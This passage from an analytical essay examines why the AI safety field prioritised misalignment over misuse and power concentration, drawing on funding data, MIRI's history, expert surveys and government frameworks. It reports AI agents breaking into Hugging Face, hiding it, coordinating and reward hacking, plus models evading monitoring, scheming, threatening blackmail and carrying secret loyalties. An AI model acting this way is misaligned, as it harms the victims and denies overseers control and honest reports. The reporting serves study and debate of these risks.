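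Commercial demand became large only after 2022, so it can't explain why the field first chose misalignment. It can help explain why the emphasis persists, but it supports some parts of the work more than others. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a future system that follows instructions perfectly until it can take over.

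There is also a market for protection against misuse. Venture investors have put about $268 million into five start-ups related to AI safety, and about 80% of it went to four that mainly sell security. The fifth, Goodfire, works on interpretability. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it would give vetted developers and US government partners access to a biology model to help them prepare for pandemics and biological attacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that in September the company promised $1 billion in subsidized cybersecurity tools, training and support to organizations that protect essential services. Both programmes bring new users to OpenAI's models.

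Nobody has found a comparable way to make money from preventing power concentration. A bank will pay to keep hackers out, but few customers will pay an AI company to limit its own power or the power of governments that buy from it. So this work depends on charities, universities and public bodies.

### How the field's work changed

The field's research seems to have changed a lot since 2010, which suggests that the difficulty of change did not lock the whole field in. The evidence is a rough measure from a dataset that one person posted on LessWrong in 2026. It lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of an organization, a grant or an important paper, and sorts them into 18 areas of work. "Foundations and strategy", which includes forecasting, philosophy about humanity's future and the mathematics of idealized agents, fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in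 2024–2026, while technical safety research rose to about 60%.

The 67% for 2005–2013 is six of nine events, and the 6% for 2024–2026 is about five of 82 events other than grants, so the number of foundational events barely changed. The dataset therefore shows that other work grew very quickly, not that people stopped doing foundational work.

The author also searched recent years in much more detail, and warns that the number of events reflects this effort rather than the amount of work done. Some dates are doubtful. The dataset puts MIRI's founding in 2005, five years too late. It starts the history of AI control in 2021, when Redwood Research opened, about two years before Redwood had a formal agenda for that work.

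The grant figures also miss much of the money that commercial demand brings in. They include only about $1 million for interpretability, although researchers published 657 papers on it in 2025, by the author's keyword count. Many of these researchers work at AI companies, and the dataset leaves out company payrolls.

The change in methods is too large for these flaws to explain. A typical member of the field wrote essays or proofs about machines that did not exist in 2010, and runs experiments on language models in 2026. People who had spent years on the mathematics of idealized agents could not prevent this change, though they had as much to lose from it as anyone.

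Much of the change came through new organizations. The dataset includes 24 that opened in 2024, more than in any other year, and many have fewer than six staff. A field can change quickly when newcomers take up new work, even if few established researchers retrain.

Researchers can change their methods without changing their threat model, though, and the dataset does not sort events by threat model. Someone who moves from proofs about idealized agents to testing whether chatbots deceive their developers has new tools, and probably a new employer, but still fears misalignment. Of the 82 recent events, 18 concern interpretability or models that researchers train to misbehave, which mostly serve work on misalignment. Another 21 concern evaluations or robustness, which can also serve work on misuse. The 26 on governance could be about any danger. These numbers are consistent with both an unchanged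 emphasis on misalignment and a substantial shift away from it.

### MIRI's changes of course

MIRI is a good case for studying lock-in because it is the oldest organization in the founding network and has changed its work often. Around 2013 it moved from public outreach to mathematical research. In 2018 it announced new lines of research and said it would keep most results private by default, because it feared the results might help others build dangerous AI. By the end of 2020 it reported limited progress on the new research.

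In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more capable than people. The researchers who worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, left that year to continue their work elsewhere. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public.

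This is strong evidence against lock-in at MIRI. The institute gave up its specialists, its reputation for a particular kind of mathematics and the purpose for which several donors had supported it. It did so because its leaders had changed their minds about tractability, which is how deliberate prioritization should work. But they changed their minds only about what would help, and still expected a superintelligence with the wrong goals to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky had feared for about 20 years.

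A founder effect would produce this pattern, in which the founder's concern survives while everything around it changes. The same pattern would appear if people at MIRI had kept reassessing the question carefully and reaching the same answer, and MIRI's history isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. MIRI also isn't typical of the field, because few organizations have a founder who stays so influential for so long.

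### How quickly priorities followed new evidence

If a field is path dependent, it should respond faster to evidence about the danger it already works on, because its people have the tools to study that danger, know whom to hire and already believe it matters. Since early 2025 there has been new evidence, or at least new arguments, about all three dangers, so the field's responses to them can be compared.

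**Misalignment.** In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to hide what they had done. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. In August OpenAI said it was slowing the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems. In September it released Astra, its most capable model at that point. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI said Astra sometimes tries to evade human monitoring.

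These incidents support the field's original concern, because agents took unauthorized actions, worked together and concealed it, as people worried about misalignment had said they might. They don't show that the agents wanted lasting control. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, which makes the attack look like a very serious case of reward hacking. OpenAI had also given them a hacking task, so they went beyond its limits rather than choosing to hack unprompted. The incidents also raise concern about misuse, since criminals would like to have such agents. Although they are evidence about the danger, they don't explain why people began to study it.

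AI companies had rules for misuse before this evidence arrived. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, set capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Three of the four dangers OpenAI tracked (cyberattacks, persuasion, and biological and other weapons of mass destruction) were mainly about misuse. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. In September 2026 OpenAI placed Astra at the highest level for cyber capabilities and gave only a small group of testers access to its full abilities.

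Members of the founding network, including Amodei, who had by then co-founded Anthropic, helped write these rules. They took misuse seriously once they had products that strangers could misuse. Programmes that train researchers were slower to address it. SPAR and MATS opened to biosecurity projects only in 2026, though separate biosecurity programmes already existed.

Two works from 2025 made the danger of concentrated power much more specific. One of them, *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their future without a coup or an AI rebellion. Governments and companies treat people fairly well partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over these roles one by one, institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if each AI system does what its owner wants. Krueger, a co-author, had already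 described this kind of slow enfeeblement with Critch in 2020.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, describes three ways AI makes deliberate seizures of power easier. Leaders could replace people who might refuse orders with AI systems loyal to them alone. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army or government later adopts. A few people could keep exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or weapons design. The proposed defences include audits for secret loyalties, rules on what AI may do for officials, and access for several independent bodies to the most capable systems. Davidson had worked at Open Philanthropy, so here too someone from inside the network widened its concerns.

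Funding for this work grew later. A member of Kulveit's group in Prague, commenting under Ngo's essay, said that the group had trouble keeping staff and finding funds between 2023 and 2025 but has grown reasonably fast since 2026. The member partly blamed the group's decision not to pursue ideas that would have made AI more capable, so its research subject was not the only cause of its difficulties. Another reader estimated that the group had received about $2 million in total, mostly from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and more recently from Coefficient Giving.

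| Danger | Evidence or argument | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI slows development, August 2026 | About a month |
| Misalignment | Apollo Research finds scheming in five of six models, December 2024 | OpenAI and Apollo publish training that reduces hidden actions about thirtyfold, September 2025 | Nine months |
| Misuse | Anthropic can't rule out that Claude Opus 4 helps with weapons, May 2025 | Stricter safeguards from the day of release | None |
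| Power concentration | *Gradual Disempowerment*, January 2025 | More money for the Prague group, 2026 | A year or more |

Path dependence predicts faster responses to misalignment than to power concentration or misuse. Responses to misalignment were faster than those to power concentration, but not clearly faster than those to misuse, which seems to have been an established priority since 2023, at least at AI companies.

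The gap for power concentration may have other explanations. A company whose agents break into another firm's computers has to act at once, whatever its researchers think about the long term, because it faces angry victims and possible lawsuits. The two works on power concentration create no such emergency. They also offered arguments rather than observations, and a funder may reasonably wait to see whether arguments survive criticism. But Bostrom had described power concentration in 2002, and Amodei had warned Open Philanthropy about it in 2015, so caution alone does not easily explain a ten-year wait until 2025.

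Demonstrations of the same kind would provide better evidence. Suppose an auditor found that an employee had secretly trained a company's model to serve him. If companies paused training and funders offered new grants within months, weak evidence would seem to explain the slow response so far. Lock-in would be a better explanation if they treated the discovery as an ordinary security problem and carried on.

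### Donors who made their money from AI

Coefficient Giving's dominance is one reason to expect lock-in, since a field with one main funder can't easily shift to work that funder won't support. But its share of the funding is shrinking. Rough public estimates put its spending on AI safety at about $400 million in 2025, close to three quarters of the money from the funders they cover, and about $1 billion in 2026, a little over half. The 2026 figures are partly guesses, and the estimates count some money twice because funders give to one another.

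The funders that are growing have different interests. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss funder formerly called Polaris Ventures, plans to give about $100 million in 2026, up from $30 million. Its main subjects include AI misuse and cooperation between AI systems. These priorities come from the people who feared suffering more than extinction. With this funding, that once-small branch of the founding network may soon have much more influence.

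The biggest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. AI safety is only part of what it funds. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) describes another $50 million for 163 local charities, arts groups and news organizations. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, may give about $250 million in 2026. The areas it lists are biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Misuse is therefore at least as prominent as misalignment, and power concentration is not listed.

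Donations from Anthropic's staff could matter even more. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be nearly $38 billion at valuations from early 2026. Other employees have already put shares into charitable funds. Much of this money may go to global health or animal welfare rather than AI safety. The total may also turn out to be far smaller, as it did with the FTX Future Fund, which had paid out only a small part of what it promised when Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in November 2022.

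There is good reason to expect a second founder effect here. Amodei and Olah, who had advised Karnofsky in 2016, later co-founded Anthropic. Many early employees came from effective altruism or joined because they feared misalignment. Employees with less time to study charities will probably ask colleagues and advisers from the same circle. Money from a new source could then support the old priorities on a much larger scale, without any donor intending to narrow the field.

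But these donors don't all hold the same view of the danger. Amodei gave the early warning about powerful organizations, and Anthropic treats misuse as a leading risk in its rules. Thousands of people work there now, and they may well spread their gifts more widely than a foundation with one strategy would. If they do, the new money will make lock-in less likely, because someone with an unusual project can ask many donors instead of one.

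Financial interest could also narrow the choice. Donors whose wealth is in AI shares gain when AI companies grow. They can support alignment research without lowering the value of their shares, and may even raise it, since better-aligned models sell better. Work on misuse also threatens that value little. But a campaign for laws limiting the power of AI companies could cost these donors a lot of money, and so could an evaluator who tells governments that a model is too dangerous to release. Even if the donors are honest, an organization that depends on them may avoid projects it expects them to dislike.

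Tallinn is a counterexample. He led an early investment round in Anthropic, yet his fund gives priority to efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. We can't infer from one person what thousands of employees will do, but later grants will show it. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum has suggested checking within five years whether more than 40% of the money for AI safety non-profits comes from Anthropic shares, and whether groups that call for binding limits on AI companies grow more slowly than the rest. To see how the new money affects the choice between threat models, one would check how much of it goes to work on power concentration.

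## What people outside the founding network chose to worry about

Nearly everyone discussed so far had some tie to the founding network, its funders or companies its members helped start. To compare the field with outsiders, we need to know what each outside group worried about most and how much it had already heard from the network.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

Three mathematicians wrote about losing control of machines decades before the network existed. One of them, Alan Turing, predicted in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, but he did not explain why they would.

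In 1960, Norbert Wiener gave a reason to worry about what is now called misalignment in the journal *Science*. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He imagined a machine that learns to plan wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country. He argued that people who can't interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

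In 1965, I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of rapid self-improvement. He argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

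None of the three could have picked up the concern from Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so it does not depend on those two men's tastes. But both men built on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, so the network did not discover the danger independently of the early scientists.

Of the three, Wiener wrote most about dangers other than misalignment, and he started with them. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he thought the machines of his day were far too crude to take over humanity. He saw the real danger as one person or a small group using them to gain more control over everyone else. He had also refused to share work that might help people build guided missiles, and had warned a union leader that automation could cause mass unemployment. By 1960 he took misalignment more seriously, partly because machines had improved enough for a draughts program to learn to beat the man who wrote it.

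### How Russell, Hinton and Bengio became worried

As early as 1995, in the first edition of the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, Stuart Russell asked what would happen if AI research succeeded. By the third edition, in 2009, he and Norvig were discussing Yudkowsky's ideas about Friendly AI. Russell later told *Quanta Magazine* that a few years after that edition, he was listening to choral music on the Paris Metro during a sabbatical when it struck him that the purpose of AI should be the quality of human experience.

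In 2014 Russell published a short argument, which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reproduces. His first premise was that the function engineers give a system to maximize may leave out things people value. If the function depends on only *k* of the *n* variables the system can affect, the system will often push the other *n* − *k* to extreme values. For example, a system that controls traffic lights and maximizes only the speed of cars might never let pedestrians cross. His second premise was that any sufficiently capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources.

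Russell drew the first premise from his own years of research on how machines choose actions and how they might learn people's goals. Bostrom and others in the network had already published versions of the second premise, so Russell's concern about misalignment was partly independent of theirs. He has also campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, so misalignment was not his only concern.

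Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, encountered the misalignment argument long before it worried him. In a 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom, who was the best-known advocate of the misalignment concern, Raffi Khatchadourian described a conversation between the two men. Hinton expected human-level AI to take many decades and feared that governments would misuse it to terrorize people.

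Hinton had been trying to design computers that work more like the brain, but in early 2023 he came to suspect that digital systems already had a better way to learn. Thousands of copies of a model can each study different data and then share what they have learned almost at once, which people can't do. He cut his forecast for AI that surpasses people to between 5 and 20 years, and left Google that May so he could speak freely. In September 2026 he called a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

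Yoshua Bengio has described a similar delay. He knew the arguments from students and from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), but did not take them to heart until he saw how well ChatGPT handled language, which he had expected to take much longer. He has said that thinking about his grandson's future made the danger harder to ignore. Bengio had closer ties to the network than Hinton did. Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, had trained at Bengio's institute, and Open Philanthropy had paid for research there since 2017. In March 2026 Bengio told Canada's House of Commons that companies must not deploy models "that can be used against us or that could evade human control", a warning that covers both misuse and misalignment.

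Hinton and Bengio had known the arguments for years and had built their careers on the technology, and they changed their minds when it improved, as people responding to evidence would. But fast progress brings every danger from AI closer, so it better explains why they began to worry than what they worried about. When they started looking for an account of what could go wrong, the most detailed ones came from the network or from people it had influenced.

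People also cite these three because they were persuaded, so a fair test has to count the experts who were not. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same progress and still considers the fear of an AI takeover unfounded.

### How AI researchers rank the dangers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those they could reach. In October 2023, 1,345 of them rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserves over the next 30 years. The scenarios that most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern were these:

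- false information such as deepfakes (86%)
- manipulation of public opinion (79%)
- dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers controlling their populations (73%)
- worse economic inequality (71%)

Neither of the two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals made this list. In the peer-reviewed version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) ranked all 11 scenarios by extreme concern, and those two came seventh and tenth.

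O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues objected in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that such surveys ask for predictions and impose their own framing. In mid-2024 they asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Their main results match the Responsible AI UK figures given earlier, so the two publications almost certainly describe the same survey.

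| Danger | Rank by extreme concern among 11 scenarios (Grace and colleagues) | Main worry, in researchers' own words (O’Donovan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Dangerous groups make powerful tools: 5th | Malicious use: 10.6% |
| Power concentration | Authoritarian rulers control their populations: 3rd | Control of AI by a few dominant actors: 3.9% |
| Misalignment | A powerful system's wrong goals cause a catastrophe: 7th. Systems with wrong goals become powerful and reduce people's role in decisions: 10th | Alignment and control: 4.0%. Existential risk: 3.4% |

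Misalignment trails misuse in both surveys, though by less than the often quoted figure of 3% suggests. Alignment and existential risk together account for up to 7.4% of answers. (O’Donovan and colleagues also have a category called "misuse", with 9.9%, but they mean incorrect or inappropriate use.)

Neither survey asked which danger could cause the worst catastrophe. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario may cause concern because it is likely or because it would be disastrous. Deepfakes already exist, which probably helps explain why they ranked first. But engineered viruses and lasting dictatorship could also be catastrophes, and respondents rated both as more concerning than AI systems with the wrong goals.

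One reason may be that many of these researchers doubt the step from a badly chosen goal to a takeover. Respondents also judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. They rated "take actions to attain power" the least likely, and it was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

After reading Russell's argument, respondents accepted that the problem matters but as a group did not give it priority. According to AI Impacts, 54% said the argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought the problem harder than others in AI. But 31% thought work on it more valuable than work on other problems in AI, 30% thought it less valuable and 39% saw no difference. The comparison was with AI research in general, not with other dangers.

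Wording also affects the answers. The survey team asked one random group how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. Another group answered the same question about "human inability to control" advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second danger is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Perhaps many people think of losing control only when someone mentions it, in which case an open question like the one from O’Donovan and colleagues understates their concern. Or the numbers may be unreliable. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team defends the survey by pointing out that four different questions all produced medians of 5% or 10%. That is good evidence that many researchers see a real chance of catastrophe, but it doesn't support any ranking of the dangers.

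The survey has ties to the network too. MIRI hosted AI Impacts in its early years, and Grace and colleagues thank Tallinn and the effective altruist philosopher Will MacAskill for their help. Some safety researchers took part, but far too few to change the results by themselves. The ties matter more for how the questions were written, including the choice to quote Russell's argument. If the ties biased the survey towards misalignment, the low rank misalignment received is more striking.

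Comparing researchers by time in the field gives a rough check on the network's influence. Those with at least 20 years in their current field had started by 2003, when hardly anyone had heard of MIRI. Of these, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, compared with 58% of all participants. The concern is therefore common among people who entered their field before the network had much influence, and somewhat more common among those who came later.

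AI Impacts published its next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar loss of power had doubled to 10%, but the underlying answers changed less than that suggests. Across the three versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, just enough to move the median from one round number to another. The question covers catastrophes of every kind, so the rise doesn't show whether misalignment has overtaken misuse. The response rate had also fallen to 10%, and the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

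All of these answers predate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews in which most respondents still thought the main risks came from how people use AI and from its effects on society. However, 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll is weak evidence because it had only 103 respondents, but it fits the earlier pattern.

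### Safety engineers and AI ethics researchers

Engineers worked on the safety of aircraft and medicines long before anyone worked on AI risk, and many people study AI as part of that tradition. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed this wider field's publications. In November 2023 they searched two large academic indexes for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found more by following citations from 11 influential papers. Of 2,783 candidates, they kept the 383 that gave making AI safe as a motive and had results that applied beyond one narrow use.

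Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, as when an image classifier fails because some of its training labels are wrong. Inadequate monitoring came second and badly specified systems third. Weak control, which includes AI agents whose goals differ from people's preferences, came fourth. The least common was undesirable behaviour, such as systems rewriting themselves or resisting correction, and this category also held the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. They concluded that AI safety is far broader than preventing existential catastrophe.

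Their method partly produces this result, because a search for "robust" will find a great deal of ordinary statistical work on noisy data. They also left out LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and most preprints, where the founding network publishes much of its work. They acknowledge that this would be a serious flaw in a study of the whole field, but it makes their sample a better comparison group by removing many of the people whose influence we want to exclude. The separation is incomplete, since their 11 starting papers include "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and other work by people close to the network.

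Of the eight types, only adversarial attacks, the sixth most common, centre on a malicious person, and none covers the concentration of power. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do not discuss this pattern, but it suggests that safety engineers, like the founding network, concentrate on behaviour nobody intends, although the engineers usually have in mind a car that misreads a road sign rather than a machine that seizes control. Engineers have long understood safety as preventing accidents, and that tradition may have made misalignment a natural subject for computer scientists regardless of what Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote.

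Researchers in AI ethics chose different concerns. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two others, who had together written a well-known critique of language models, replied that the letter ignored harms already under way. They named three main harms, which were the exploitation of workers and the taking of their data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few people's hands. The safety field had studied the last of these least. The four critics had large companies in mind more than coups, but they came to the subject without the founding network's help.

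Gebru and Bender knew the network's arguments well and rejected them, so lack of information doesn't explain the difference. Their values explain part of it, because both gave priority to people whom AI already harms. Gebru became known for research showing that face analysis systems misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men, and AI ethics grew up around findings of this kind, so a founder effect may have shaped that field too. Researchers in the two fields rarely write papers together, so they have had few chances to test their priorities against each other's.

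Support for the pause letter, which the network organized, is a poor measure of agreement about misalignment, because people signed it for different reasons. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with some of the experts who signed. Several considered misinformation one of the most urgent dangers. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, feared that propagandists would use AI to manipulate politics.

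### Governments

The British government assembled its first team on the risks of advanced AI in 2023. Its leader was the investor Ian Hogarth, who had just written a newspaper article calling for a slower race to "God-like" AI. His advisory board included Bengio and Christiano, but also the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Krueger helped plan the research. The team became the AI Safety Institute that November, and Irving, who had proposed debate as an alignment method, joined to lead research. Network members had therefore put the case for misalignment to these officials in person.

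The officials made loss of control one of four priorities for the institute's tests, alongside abilities useful for weapons or hacking, effects on society, and the security of AI systems. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or free speech. The institute kept working on misalignment and launched a £15 million fund for alignment research that July. The American institute, where Christiano had been head of AI safety, also dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025 and shifted its focus to cyberattacks and weapons.

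This might reflect a considered judgement that misuse is worse than misalignment. It may also be what any government would do, because its police, spies and soldiers know how to respond to a terrorist who uses a chatbot, and ministers can easily explain the danger to voters.

Chinese officials have had less contact with the network, though Chinese scientists have met Russell, Hinton and Bengio at conferences on AI risk. The officials have accepted loss of control over AI as a real danger but have not put it first. In September 2024 a national committee on cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers faulty models and data, cyberattacks, false information, and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also lists, near the end, the possibility that AI will acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. A second version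 a year later gave loss of control more prominence.

More than 30 governments nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs and for which the British institute provides the secretariat. The report has three categories of risk:

- **Malicious use** covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions** covers unreliable systems and loss of control.
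- **Systemic risks** covers effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

Misalignment is therefore the main element of one topic out of eight, and the report treats it cautiously. It describes a chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user, but says it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), distinguished systems that actively undermine control from a slower process in which people hand over decisions they can no longer follow. It noted that researchers had paid most attention to systems that undermine control without anyone having designed them to.

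Neither the Chinese framework nor the international report gives much space to rulers who might use AI to stay in power. That omission is weak evidence about the size of the danger, because officials have little reason to list their own governments as threats. The survey, whose respondents ranked authoritarian control third, is better evidence on this point.

### One serious danger or the leading one

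People who thought seriously about very capable AI, from Turing in 1951 to a Chinese standards committee in 2024, repeatedly came to worry about humans losing control of it. This makes it hard to argue that the worry is peculiar to Yudkowsky's circle. But none of the outside groups ranked misalignment above all other dangers, and the outsiders who came closest, Russell, Hinton and Bengio, had all encountered the network's ideas before they began warning about it.

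That link between contact and agreement could come from good arguments or from inherited priorities. In the earlier invented example, independent outsiders had a 60% chance of agreeing with the field if deliberate comparison produced its focus and a 20% chance if a founder effect did. Suppose that for outsiders who have read the network's books, those chances are 60% and 50%. Their views are then weaker evidence either way. Their agreement multiplies the odds of deliberate comparison by 1.2 instead of 3, and their disagreement multiplies those odds by 0.8 instead of 0.5.

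There is a reasonable case for ranking misalignment first. Most of these groups were answering other questions, about harms within 30 years, published engineering problems or threats to national security. Someone who, like Bostrom, prioritises existential risks will set aside deepfakes and fraud and may then rank misalignment first, although a lasting dictatorship would also count as an existential risk.

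People who are persuaded that misalignment should come first are more likely to join AI safety, which skews surveys of both the field and outsiders. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers study the case for this view, 300 are persuaded, and 200 of those take jobs in AI safety. A survey of the new recruits would find 100% agreement and a survey of the 800 who stayed outside would find 12.5%, although the argument persuaded 30% of the whole group. So the field's consensus overstates how convincing the argument is, and a survey of outsiders understates it.

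A better measure would come from people who hear the whole argument and whose careers don't depend on the answer. The nearest example is a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Grace and colleagues cite. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, debated the risks with specialists for months. At the end, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts, and the debate had barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. But the superforecasters also badly underestimated AI, giving it only about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.
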